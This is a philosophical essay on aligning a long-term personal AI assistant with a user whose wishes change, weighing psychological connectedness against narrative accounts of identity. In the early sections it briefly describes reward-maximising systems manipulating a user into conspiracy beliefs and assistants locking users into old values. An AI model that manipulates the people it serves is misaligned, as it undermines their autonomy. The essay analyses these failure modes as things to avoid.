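# The life story as a basis for aligning an AI to one person

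## What an assistant needs to know about the person it acts for

AI assistants increasingly keep memories of their users, and one assistant may work for the same person for years. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or would endorse, has mostly treated a person's wishes as fixed. But wishes change over the years, so the assistant needs a rule for when a person's earlier, present and later wishes conflict. Philosophers have debated similar problems about personal identity since the seventeenth century, and two of their ideas could supply a rule. One is to measure how strongly the stages of a person's life are connected psychologically and weight the wishes of each stage in proportion. The other is to rely on the story the person tells about their life.

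Suppose Nora, at thirty-two, tells her assistant to save a fifth of her pay every month towards a house in the village where she grew up, and to refuse if she ever asks for the money for something else. At forty-one she asks for it so she can open a restaurant in the city. At sixty-five she will probably care about neither the house nor the restaurant and will wish the money were in a pension. Nora is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for, at all three ages.

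Person-indexed alignment means aligning an AI to one person, so that what it should do depends on who that person is over time. A rule such as "do not lie" applies to every user, but whether to release the savings depends on facts about Nora, and the difficulty is saying which ones.

### "Do what the user wants"

Telling the assistant to do what Nora wants doesn't settle what it should do, because she has wanted two incompatible things, and her earlier wish was partly about what should happen if she changed her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller version of this problem, in which Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

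Perhaps "wants" just means "wants now". *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) adopts that reading and tests whether language models can keep track of a user's current preferences. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events change some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. The model then chooses among five replies, one of which fits the old preference if it has changed. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

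The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Still, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did no better on a sample of questions when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated what had changed raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. A model can evidently have everything the user said and still miss that something about her has changed.

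Other papers also address how to detect a change in preferences. *TransMem* (2026) describes a memory that records how one preference replaced another. As a rule of thumb, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible sign of a real shift. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that users can want an assistant to act more or less independently at work than in private life, and that the four memory systems it tested did not adapt reliably.

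Nora's assistant already knows that she has changed her mind, so better detection of such changes would not help much. *HorizonBench* counts the current preference as correct by definition. That is reasonable for the style of an answer, but much less so when the user asked in advance for her earlier preference to override a later one.

Carroll and colleagues put the difficulty formally. In the standard mathematical model of a decision-making AI, one reward function scores every action. They let the reward function vary with the person's state of mind, θ, so that the same person can score the same action differently at different times. If no policy comes out best under every reward function the person could come to have, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to choose whose scores count. Three of the candidates, applied to Nora:

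- Initial reward scores every step by the state of mind at the start, θ₀. If the start is Nora at thirty-two, the savings stay locked.
- Real-time reward scores each step by the state of mind at that step, θₜ. On the day she asks, this favours the restaurant, though the later Noras will score the later steps.
- Final reward scores the whole course by the last state of mind, θ_H. The pension wins.

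Maximising real-time reward, final reward or initial reward can each lead to bad results. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Before he believes them, Bob scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100, so a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him if it plans over three steps or more. A system that maximises final reward will convert him even over a single step. A system that maximises initial reward won't convert Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one and convert him again if he recovers.

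The paper compares eight objectives and finds problems with all of them. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition. Inaction would hardly be neutral for Nora, because it leaves the money where her younger self put it.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence in Bob's case can look desirable if the description changes but the mathematical structure stays the same. The structure alone may therefore not be enough to identify the right objective. If so, the assistant needs to know something about the person that isn't in the reward numbers.

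One candidate is what the person would want if better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats this as a partial solution. It works if Nora wants the restaurant because she has learned that the village floods, but it fails for genuine value change, where someone drifts or deliberately takes up a new way of life and their later wishes are no better informed than their earlier ones. The paper proposes that, instead of matching preferences, the assistant be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty, respects the person's autonomy in hard choices and lets their values grow without manipulating them. Nora's assistant could follow all of this sensible advice and still not know whether to release the money.

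Another option is to combine the wishes of different times, with weights. An assistant that learns from history already does this, whether or not its designers meant it to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent the assistant's picture of its user as a running average:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Here V is what the user values, M is the assistant's model of it, and λ is the speed of learning. With λ at 0.1, values from ten steps before the latest count for about 35% as much as the latest, and values the user has not yet formed don't count at all. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that the assistant pulls its user back towards M. In their model, strong alignment can therefore hold people to values they would otherwise have left behind, which they call value lock-in. They did not measure this pull, but they cite experiments in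 which AI systems shifted people's opinions. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues for weighing the values of past, present and future selves together.

Recency is a crude basis for the weights in any case. Nora at forty-one may have more in common with herself at twenty than with the person she was during a bad year at thirty-nine. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask for more than recency weighting. They propose that an AI should help keep the whole path of a person's preferences coherent, and that the path should be one the person endorses on reflection. The two philosophical ideas differ on what would make a path coherent.

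### Whose assistant, and whose wish

Two questions about identity are easy to confuse here. The philosopher Marya Schechtman separated them in a 1996 book and devoted half of it to each.

The reidentification question is what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another time. For an assistant, the question is whose assistant it is. If a woman with a new surname, a new phone and a voice roughened by surgery asks an assistant to open an archive that somebody started eleven years ago, the assistant needs to know whether she is the person who started it. A password or a passport is usually enough to establish that.

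The characterization question is what makes an action, experience or trait truly a given person's own. A man who has just argued with his manager tells his assistant, at two in the morning, to send his resignation. It is clear who he is, but not whether the wish is really his or will be gone by breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) connects this question with "Who am I really?", which people ask in an identity crisis.

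Nora's case is a question of characterization. At forty-one she can prove that she is the woman who set up the savings plan, but this doesn't help the assistant, because it shows only that both wishes came from her. Reidentification still matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, someone has to persist through the years to gather them into a story, so the narrative answer to the characterization question seems to presuppose some answer about persistence. An assistant with a reliable login can usually take persistence for granted.

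### Connectedness and continuity

The idea of measuring how closely two stages of a life are connected grew out of attempts to answer the reidentification question. John Locke held that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if their consciousness extends to that earlier person's thoughts and actions, which most readers take to mean remembering them. In *Memory*, part of a 1785 work, Thomas Reid replied with the story of a soldier.

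A boy takes a beating at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he still remembers the beating when he captures an enemy standard in his first battle. As a general late in life, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the beating. By Locke's test, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general must be the boy. But the general doesn't remember the beating, so the same test also implies that he is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

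Reid concluded that memory gives people evidence of their identity but cannot be what makes them the same person over time. Later followers of Locke kept the psychological approach and repaired it by distinguishing two relations.

Psychological connectedness is the degree to which memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and character directly link two stages of a life. Strong connectedness requires many links. If a surgeon implanted one person's memory of walking in Antarctica in someone else, that one memory would not make the recipient the traveller. An intention that someone later carries out is also a link, and so is a lasting belief. Reid's general might have forgotten the beating he received as a boy but still have the same temper.

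Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general is continuous with the boy because he is strongly connected to the officer, who was strongly connected to the boy. Continuity can therefore hold between two stages of a life that have hardly any direct links between them. It is also transitive, because chains join end to end, and this removes Reid's contradiction.

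Some invented numbers show why the difference matters for an assistant. Let connectedness run from 0 to 1, and let 0.5 count as strong. Say that boy and officer stand at 0.6, officer and general at 0.6, and boy and general at 0.1. Continuity then returns the same "yes" for every pair, so it cannot rank the boy's wishes against the general's. Connectedness can. Connectedness weighting counts the interests of each stage in proportion to its connectedness to a chosen reference stage, r:

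value of an action = Σᵢ C(i, r) × uᵢ

where C(i, r) is the connectedness of stage i to the reference stage and uᵢ is how good the action is for stage i. With the general as reference, the general counts for 1, the officer for 0.6 and the boy for 0.1. With the officer as reference, the boy and the general count for 0.6 each. So the rule needs somebody to pick the reference stage, and in an assistant the default will be whoever is typing. It also needs a way to add up a lost memory and a surviving ambition, for which the definition supplies no unit.

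Derek Parfit, who set out the modern definitions of both relations in 1984, argued that a person may care less about a distant future self because connectedness fades. Reid would have rejected this reasoning, since he held that personal identity has no degrees and that all rights, obligations and accountability rest on it. Presumably he would have said that the savings plan is as much Nora's at forty-one as on the day she made it.

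### The life story as a rival

The narrative approach starts from the characterization question and answers that an action, experience or trait is someone's own if it has a proper place in their self-narrative, the largely implicit story by which a person links the events of their life and understands who they are. Schechtman's version, the narrative self-constitution view, adds that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives in this way. She was writing about persons, not software, but it is easy to sketch how her view might apply to Nora. If Nora thinks of herself as someone who left the village and always meant to go back, the old instruction may have a strong claim on the assistant even though she has changed in most other respects and barely remembers giving it. If she has come to think of the house as her mother's dream, which she took over without noticing, that claim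 may quickly lose its force. Her memories and character would stay almost exactly the same, so her connectedness to her earlier self would hardly change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar point, citing Schechtman, when it objects that adding up the time-slices of a life ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. It goes no further, and nobody appears to have proposed the life story itself as a target for alignment.

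### What could settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what an assistant ought to do, which measurement cannot settle. Argument can show that a rule contradicts itself, as Reid's did with Locke's test, or that it permits something its defenders cannot accept, as the case of Bob does with real-time reward. But argument is a poor way to find out how people live. If a philosopher claims that everyone understands their life as a story, one credible person who doesn't is a serious problem for the claim. Even a few testimonies or clinical cases can therefore matter a great deal, though they cannot show how common such people are.

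Experiments and repeated surveys are better for measuring quantities and, where researchers control what happens, for identifying causes. To calibrate *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event in their lives might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. However, thirteen weeks is much shorter than Nora's nine years, and no rating can show that the newer preference should take priority.

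Records of what people asked for and chose can cover those years, but they probably won't show why a person's choices changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's moral choices over several sessions, and some participants came to rely on fewer features of the scenarios. Perhaps they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps they had stopped weighing everything in front of them, in which case an AI might do better to follow their earlier choices. The choices alone could not show why any one person had changed. Nora's assistant has nine years of messages and bank transfers, but unless she has told it why she wants the restaurant, the reason may not be in them.

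## How a life story is said to make a person

Schechtman came to the life story through a complaint about the psychological theories that descend from Locke. Identity matters to people because ordinary practices depend on it, and Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), picks out four that a theory of identity should explain:

- Survival. A woman facing brain surgery wants to know whether she will wake up afterwards. Hearing that somebody very like her will wake up is not much comfort.
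- Moral responsibility. It is fair to blame people only for what they themselves did.
- Self-interested concern. A person has a reason to dread her own toothache next week that differs in kind from her reasons for minding about a stranger's.
- Compensation. A benefit makes up for a hardship only if it goes to whoever suffered the hardship. Nine years without holidays may be worth it to Nora if she ends up in the house, but not if some other woman does.

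### Why psychological continuity seems not to be enough

Continuity theorists base all four practices on overlapping chains of psychological links. In their view, the patient survives if someone wakes up whose mind resembles hers and developed from it gradually enough. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with the Finnish journal niin & näin, Schechtman objects that this kind of similarity is either too weak to support the practices or the wrong kind of relation.

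Suppose a machine copied Nora's mind into another body overnight. The copy remembers opening the savings account and still means to buy the house, and her mind grew out of Nora's. Most people would probably still hesitate to say that giving the copy the house compensates Nora for nine years of going without. A continuity theorist can exclude the copy by adding that only one person at a time can be continuous with the earlier Nora, but that doesn't explain why anyone should care about continuity.

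Parfit drew the opposite lesson from a case of this kind. He imagined a surgeon who transplants each half of a person's brain into a different body. The two survivors cannot both be the original person, since they are two and she was one, but he thought the outcome was about as good for her as ordinary survival. He concluded that the psychological relation, not identity, is what matters. Readers differ over what he thought follows for the four practices. Schechtman reads him as saying that no account of identity could support them, so they have no real basis and people should consider revising them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes him as officially agnostic, because he thought one could defend that conclusion and could equally defend basing the practices on the psychological relation.

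Schechtman thinks a better account is possible. In her view, the trouble starts when philosophers divide a life into momentary stages, treat each as complete in itself, and then look for a relation that joins them. The example of the implanted memory of Antarctica depends on this assumption, because it supposes that a surgeon could move a memory from one life to another unchanged. She objects that a memory takes part of its content from the rest of the life, before and after the event, so someone who had never left Spain would not remember the ice as the traveller does.

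*Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* accepts this point about memory but notes that it implies nothing about how people are connected to their past. Someone could agree that memories can't be transplanted and still count them as links to the past. Schechtman supplied the missing step in 2001 with "empathic access", the idea that a past action is really mine only if I have some direct relationship to it.

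### What the story adds

On Schechtman's narrative self-constitution view, the four practices raise the characterization question. The patient wants to know what would make the waking experience hers, and a judge wants to know what makes the act the defendant's. In each case, Schechtman looks for the answer in the person's self-narrative.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it makes sense for me to anticipate a future experience as mine if it will fit coherently and accurately into the story I am still telling. On this account, my concern for my future is concern for the whole of a life that extends over time, rather than one momentary stage's interest in the welfare of another. I am responsible for an action if it flowed from my central values, beliefs and experiences, so that I can tell a coherent story connecting it with the rest of my life. Compensation presumably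 works in a similar way. Nora can understand the lean years as having been for the sake of the house, and this understanding makes the years and the house parts of one undertaking.

The same entry raises an objection to the whole approach. People get their life stories wrong. If someone corrects Nora's story by checking how the events of her life are actually connected, then those events were already connected, and the story only describes a unity that existed without it. Nora might also have plenty of psychological unity without ever telling herself a story.

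Schechtman replies that people keep track of their story all the time and that doing so changes what they experience and do. When she sat down at her computer to answer the interviewer's questions, she understood herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, doing something with a particular significance and possible consequences, and this affected what she wrote. The reply is convincing for plans and commitments, because someone who sees today's work as part of a longer project will often act differently. It is weaker for a childhood illness or a parent's early death, which would have shaped a person however they later understood it.

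### What Schechtman means by a narrative

She admits that she has no tidy definition, and relies on three features that narratives share with lives and that psychological continuity lacks.

One is holism. An event in a narrative has its character only because of its place in the whole, and she thinks events in a life are like this too. Lives have a developmental shape. People respond to a child as someone near the beginning, and when someone dies young with projects unfinished, they see an unfinished life much as they might see an unfinished story. A chain of psychological links has no such shape and could in principle go on forever.

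Camp points out in *Stories and Selves* that an event's meaning in a narrative depends on what it contributes to the ending, which nobody has reached while still living. At forty-one, Nora cannot know whether the restaurant will lead to her success or prove an expensive detour. An assistant that consulted her story would have to act on it while it was unfinished.

Events in a narrative also differ in significance. A wedding usually matters more than a haircut, and some events become important only in retrospect, such as a stop at a coffee shop where someone meets her future partner. Psychological links, by contrast, all contribute in basically the same way. A defender of connectedness weighting could give important links more weight, but she would then need an account of which links are important, and the person's own story is an obvious place to look for one.

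The remaining feature is that following a narrative means holding several points of view at once. A reader keeps track of how things look to the characters, to the narrator and to herself. People likewise act from the present while appreciating how things looked to them earlier and how they may look later, and sometimes they take the long view of their whole life. Schechtman relies on this feature most in answering Parfit, because it connects people to their past and future within experience itself. It is also why she compares a life to a narrative rather than a sonata, which also has holism and passages that differ in significance. She says she goes back and forth on whether the word "narrative" is worth the confusion it causes.

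Much of the confusion about life stories comes from thinking of novels, in which every event can have a purpose and every chapter a theme. Schechtman requires neither, and biographies and regional histories are narratives too. She thinks a person's story is mostly implicit, and that people put parts of it into words when they need to explain themselves to somebody. According to *Narrativity and medicine*, she later distinguished a weak sense of having a life-narrative from a middling one. In the weak sense, a person organises her life by an implicit knowledge of what has happened to her, without which she could hardly function. In the middling sense, she also understands how the events are connected, and can draw on parts of that understanding when a situation calls for it. Galen Strawson rejects even this requirement, arguing in *Against Narrativity* that some people don't live this way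 at all.

Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, concedes that self-narratives select, interpret and reconstruct, but points out that ordinary memory does so too, often usefully. Someone may vividly remember the diner with the great pie but get the colour of the rental car wrong. Psychologists who study such errors argue that many of them occur because memory condenses and updates the past to serve present needs, and that perfect reproduction would often be less useful. This answers the charge that reconstruction must mislead, but it doesn't establish how far a particular story has drifted from the facts, so Schechtman also needs limits on how much a self-narrative can reconstruct.

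### The articulation and reality constraints

Under the articulation constraint, the narrator "should be able to explain why he does what he does", and why he believes and feels what he does. He need not have explained it already. Schechtman at her computer meets the constraint because she could have told anyone who asked what she was doing and why it mattered to her, though she had probably not rehearsed the answer.

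Her example of failure is a man whose behaviour towards his brother shows a hostility he is unaware of. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, explain how she treats the case. The hostility is part of his self-narrative, because it influences what he does and helps to explain it. But he cannot put it into words or make sense of it, so it belongs to him less fully than the parts he can explain. Failing the constraint is therefore a matter of degree. (Confusingly, Schechtman calls this hostility "implicit" as well, but here the word means that the man has no access to it, whereas most of a normal self-narrative is implicit only in going unspoken.)

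Mackenzie and Poltera disagree with this verdict. They argue that the man lacks control over his hostility because he cannot reflect on it, so he is not autonomous with respect to it, but it may still be central to who he is. They quote the philosopher Hilde Nelson, who wrote that "one's identity isn't simply a function of one's self-knowledge". An assistant that had read ten years of the man's messages might notice the hostility long before he did. On Schechtman's 1996 view, the assistant should give the hostility less weight than what he can sincerely explain about his brother. On Mackenzie and Poltera's view, the hostility could be as much his as anything he says, although that alone would not permit the assistant to act on it.

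The constraint is also easier or harder to meet depending on what the person has to explain. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* states it as a requirement that people be able to explain why they have adopted their narrative, which is much harder than explaining what they do in terms of it. Nora can easily say that she is saving because she means to go back to the village, but she might not be able to say why she came to think of herself as someone who would go back. Plenty of sensible people could not answer such a question about themselves. The wording Mackenzie and Poltera quote from the 1996 book supports the easier requirement.

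The reality constraint requires a life story to fundamentally cohere with the facts about human beings and their surroundings. It rules out delusions, gross factual errors, and stories that their tellers won't revise when the evidence goes against them. It does not require accurate memory or agreement about what events mean. If Nora says she left the village at seventeen when she was eighteen, her story passes. It also passes if she describes leaving as an escape while her brother calls it desertion, because both accounts fit what happened. But if she still insists that she has bought the house and lives there after seeing the deeds in somebody else's name, that part of her story fails.

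Schechtman bases these limits on more than a general preference for truth. A self-narrative lets a person make promises, accept blame and be understood, and nobody could do these things with people whose history she had invented. The constraints therefore come partly from the facts and partly from the purposes the story serves among other people. *Narrative Devices* gives a different justification: people want a story worth having, one that they can live with and that helps them make sense of the world and keep up long-term projects. A flattering fiction might meet that standard for a while, so Schechtman's reason seems to support the factual limit more securely. However, Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that her limit excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood.

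Both constraints leave much undecided. Bank records can show when Nora began to save and how much, but many stories with different reasons for her saving could fit those records.

### How other narrative philosophers differ

Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor require more of a life story than Schechtman does. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that a quest is what unifies a life. A person seeks what is good for a human being, learns more about what that is as she goes, and can succeed or fail. Schechtman doesn't require a quest, so on her account someone who drifts from job to job can still have a story that makes her a person. MacIntyre also held that people enter stories already under way and are at most co-authors of their own.

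Taylor's *Sources of the Self* (1989) ties identity to an orientation towards the good. People need to know where they stand in relation to what they find worthwhile. Because this changes over time, they need a story of how they got there and where they are heading. Strawson reads this as an ethical claim about how people ought to live. An assistant built on Taylor's view would ask whether the restaurant takes Nora closer to what she thinks makes a life good, whereas one built on Schechtman's would ask only whether the restaurant has a place in her story.

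Paul Ricoeur thought that philosophers had confused two meanings of "identity", which Arca (2018) sets out in *Opaque Selves*. Idem identity is sameness, which in a person takes the form of character, the lasting dispositions by which others recognise her. Ipse identity is selfhood, and its model is keeping a promise. Someone who promises commits to keeping her word even if her wishes or opinions change, so ipse identity can persist after idem identity is lost. Narrative connects the two by showing how a person's character came about and by carrying her commitments forward into a life plan. *Beyond Our Behavior* (2020), which draws on Ricoeur to discuss algorithmic personalisation, describes self-constancy as a kind of promise to vary within limits.

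Connectedness seems a poor measure of ipse identity. Nora gave the instruction to refuse her later requests precisely in case she changed, so the change alone can hardly cancel it. But Ricoeur also thought the demand for constancy comes from other people who are counting on us. His account would clearly apply if Nora had promised her dying mother to keep the savings for the house, but it is less clear that it applies to an instruction she gave to software about her own money.

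Daniel Dennett and David Velleman disagree about whether the character in the story exists. Dennett compares the self to an object's centre of gravity, which is useful to engineers although it is not a physical part of the object. The self is a similar abstraction that helps us make sense of what a body says and does. He says people try to make "all our material cohere into a single good story" (quoted by Mackenzie and Poltera), and that the self is the story's main fictional character. On this view, the story cannot misreport a person's real wishes, because there is no self apart from the story to have them.

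Velleman accepts that people invent themselves in this way but denies that the result must be fiction, because the narrator also acts. Someone who thinks of herself as punctual leaves the house in good time, partly because she would find it harder to understand herself if she were late, and so her description comes true. Schechtman says her own view has only a small element of constructivism. Velleman's has a larger one, which matters for assistants because if people act to fit their stories, whoever changes the story is likely to change what they do.

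### The moral self and the basic person

Schechtman has revised her view since 1996. Mackenzie and Poltera report that in a 2007 paper she distinguished the narrative by which people constitute themselves as persons from the one by which they constitute themselves as selves. The first requires them to recognise that they continue over time and to accept that their past actions affect their present rights and duties, but they need not feel anything for their earlier selves. The second requires empathic access, so actions from which they have become alienated drop out of the narrative. A single person's life may therefore contain a succession of self-narratives. Nora at forty-one could accept that the savings instruction was hers and created an obligation, yet find nothing of herself in it. Mackenzie and Poltera reject the distinction, arguing that it assumes a present self without internal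 conflict, when people can be estranged from what they want today as well as from what they wanted ten years ago.

*Staying Alive* (2014) made the larger revision, in response to an objection from Eric Olson and others. Locke defined a person as a being that can reason and reflect on itself, which newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot do. But nothing seems to come into existence when a child gains this ability, or to cease to exist when an old man loses it. Olson concluded that a human organism is a person for only part of its existence, just as it might be a homeowner for only part of it. If so, a theory about Lockean persons cannot explain what makes us the same individuals from birth to death.

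Schechtman accepted the objection but not the conclusion that we are fundamentally organisms. She now separates the moral self from the basic person. The moral self is Locke's person, who understands herself as continuing over time and can answer for what she does. Being a moral self requires narrative capacities and comes in degrees. A basic person needs no such capacities, only to live the kind of life that persons live. In a review of *Staying Alive*, Martin lists what goes into such a life: the individual's own physical and psychological attributes, her everyday activities and dealings with others, and the social institutions that make those dealings possible. No single element is essential. Biological, psychological and social continuities together make someone the same person over time.

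Bělohrad (2014), in *On Schechtman's Person Life View*, uses a stabbing to separate two questions. The police first want to know who did it, meaning which individual the act literally belongs to. They need that answer before anyone can sensibly ask whether the stabbing was self-defence, but it doesn't settle the second question. If it was self-defence, the act may not reveal anything about the killer's moral self.

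Stories still matter for basic persons, but other people may tell them. Parents talk and sing to a baby as someone at the start of a life, which helps her become a moral self. When a relative has dementia, Schechtman says, her history and the family's history with her are both important in working out which decisions to make for her and how to make them. Bělohrad describes the resulting narrative as intersubjective because others may recognise, reject or shape a person's account of herself.

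Martin's main doubt is about what unifies such a life. Schechtman calls a person a unified locus of practical concerns, but a string quartet, which is four people, can also be the focus of people's concern. He thinks she has shown that persons have some special unity but hasn't said enough about what it is.

In her 2026 paper, Schechtman gives other people an even earlier role in forming a life story. She draws on the developmental psychologist Robyn Fivush, who holds that children learn from adults how to turn memories into a personal history. For example, a child says "strawberries" at bedtime, and her parent adds that they bought them at the shop, that she wouldn't share them, and that her brother was sad and she said sorry. The parent then asks whether she would like some on her birthday cake. Fivush traces this development in another researcher's recordings of a girl called Emily talking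 at bedtime, made over 15 months from the age of two. Emily first described brief, separate events. Later she described longer ones, linked them by cause, and included what other people thought and felt. Schechtman now says that people constitute themselves by becoming self-narrators within a social and cultural framework, and she puts less weight on the finished narrative.

### What the revision changes for an assistant

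Schechtman does not discuss AI alignment, but her revision matters for any attempt to base alignment on a life story. On her 1996 view, someone who can no longer narrate her life is no longer fully a person, so an assistant guided only by the self-narrative of a principal with dementia would have less and less of a principal as the disease advanced. On the 2014 view, she remains a person throughout. Her story may bear on whether to honour an old commitment or sell the house, but keeping her warm, safe and in touch with her sister doesn't depend on it. The life story can therefore be at most part of what guides the assistant.

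Because moral selfhood comes in degrees, the assistant could also rely on the story more in some matters than in others. A woman with early dementia may be able to explain why she wants to see her sister but not why she wants to move her pension. If the articulation constraint were applied to each decision separately, the assistant would give full weight to her explanation about the visit and be more cautious about the pension.

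When a person can no longer narrate her own life, it is harder to say whose narration should count. Suppose Nora is eighty and cannot say what she wants. Her daughter says Nora kept the village house only out of guilt. Her brother says it was the one thing Nora never gave up on. Both accounts may fit every record the assistant holds. Schechtman insists that other people, like the person herself, cannot make a story true by telling it. This rules out false accounts but doesn't settle which of these two the assistant should accept.

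The assistant may also be one of the narrators. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues that a person's self-narrative is already spread across the people around them, and that chatbots are becoming another place to keep it. Many users experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", even though most don't think it is conscious. Relying on others in this way often helps people examine a misleading or self-serving account of themselves. It also makes them vulnerable. For example, relatives may keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes until she finds it hard to see herself as having outgrown them. An assistant that has talked with Nora for decades will have partly shaped the story it consults.

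## One decision judged by connectedness and by life story

Most people think it is foolish to choose a small pleasure now that will lead to great pain later. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, gave the usual explanation, which is that a rational person cares equally about all parts of her future. Her feelings in a year should therefore matter to her as much as her feelings in the next minute, provided she can predict both equally well. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected this requirement, and connectedness weighting depends largely on his reasons.

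### Parfit's argument for caring less

Parfit thought that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological relations, with no soul or other deep fact, and that the relations that matter are continuity and connectedness. Continuity holds in full between any two stages of an ordinary life, so it can't justify a discount, and he had to show that connectedness matters too. If you learned that two days from now you would remember only what you experience tomorrow, you would probably be horrified, even though your memory would still be continuous because each day would overlap with the next. New loves, ambitions and character traits could likewise replace all the old ones without breaking continuity, and most people would still mind.

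Connectedness, the argument goes, is one of the two reasons people have for special concern about their own future, and it is nearly always weaker over longer periods. When one reason for caring is weaker, it can't be irrational to care less. Because the discount is for weak connection rather than distance in time, it hardly applies to the near future. Someone is about as closely connected to herself next month as to herself tomorrow, but she is much less closely connected to herself in forty years.

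A defender of equal concern might reply that all the parts of her future are equally hers. Parfit accepts this but thinks it is trivial. All of his relatives are equally his relatives, and since Darwin we know that these include the birds outside his window. If he leaves most of his money to his children, being equally his relatives doesn't entitle his cousins or the birds to equal shares.

A better objection is that perhaps connectedness does matter, but only a far greater loss of it than anyone suffers in ordinary life would justify caring less about one's future. Parfit admits that his earlier reply to this assumed its own conclusion. He now replies that connectedness is one of the reasons for concern, so less of it must permit less concern. That also comes close to restating the conclusion. Someone could dread losing all her memories and still deny that ordinary ageing should affect how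 much she cares about her pension.

Even if the argument works, it permits people to discount their future but doesn't require them to. It also leaves a problem about great imprudence, such as that of a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. He may not be irrational if his discount rate isn't too steep, and Parfit has no account of how steep is too steep. But Parfit thinks we should still criticise the boy, so he calls such imprudence morally wrong. The boy's attitude to himself at sixty-five resembles his attitude to his friends' aged parents, and it is wrong to impose the risk of an early death on anyone. Like future generations, future selves have no vote and can't defend themselves. Bernard Williams, reviewing *Reasons and Persons* in the London Review of Books, remarked that feckless readers who had hoped to be liberated would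 find that imprudence was "not irrational but immoral".

An assistant that applied the discount without the moral reply would leave out the part of Parfit's view that protects the older person. It's also doubtful that the assistant is entitled to discount at all. Parfit permits a woman of forty-five to care less about herself at sixty-five because she is only weakly connected to that later self. Her assistant isn't a stage of her life, so this reason doesn't apply to it directly. It might adopt her priorities because it works for her, but that assumes it works for her as she is now and not for her across her whole life.

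The moral reply could also allow too much interference. Parfit says we should prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, even if this takes coercion. He grants the standard objections that people do better to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake. The second objection matters for software that has to guess how a woman will feel in twenty years.

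### The book or the flat

Connectedness weighting turns this permission into a rule. It multiplies the benefit to each stage of a life by that stage's connectedness to the reference stage, then adds up the results.

Suppose Ruth is forty-five and her assistant manages her savings. It can reserve them for a year of unpaid leave, so that she can finish a book she began at twenty-nine, or put them into a small flat. The leave would be lonely and difficult, but the finished book would mean more to her as she got older. The flat would immediately end years of short rentals, but it is on the fourth floor without a lift, and she will probably have to give it up by sixty-five. Invented benefits for three stages of her life, with her present self as the reference, give these results:

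| | Now | In 5 years | In 20 years | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness to Ruth now | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| Benefit of the book | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Benefit of the flat | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 12.8 |

Without weights, the book wins by 18 to 16. With weights, the flat wins by 12.8 to 9.2. The flat's total is 8 + (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 12.8, and the book's is 2 + (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 10) = 9.2.

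Both options give Ruth 6 in five years' time, so the middle column makes no difference. The flat is better by 6 now and the book is better by 8 in twenty years, so the book scores higher overall only if the distant stage has a weight above 0.75. The assistant would need to know whether Ruth at sixty-five counts more or less than three-quarters as much as Ruth today. It would also need to know why Ruth today should be the reference stage, which is an open question for any weighting rule.

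Parfit would probably not have accepted the rule in this form. He discusses imaginary cases in which two people fuse into one person who is partly connected to each. He says it would be too crude to call survival with half the usual connections half as good as ordinary survival, because it also matters whether the changes are welcome. If hypnosis cured someone of laziness, untidiness, a fear of flying and an addiction to nicotine, and also erased her memories of a wretched life, she would lose many connections and might be delighted. Likewise, Ruth might be less connected to herself at sixty-five partly because she will be less anxious by then, and it would be odd to count her future self for less because of that.

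The rule also ignores continuity, which Parfit thought mattered too. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, shows one way to include it. The weight of a future stage becomes

(1 − λ) × connectedness + λ × continuity

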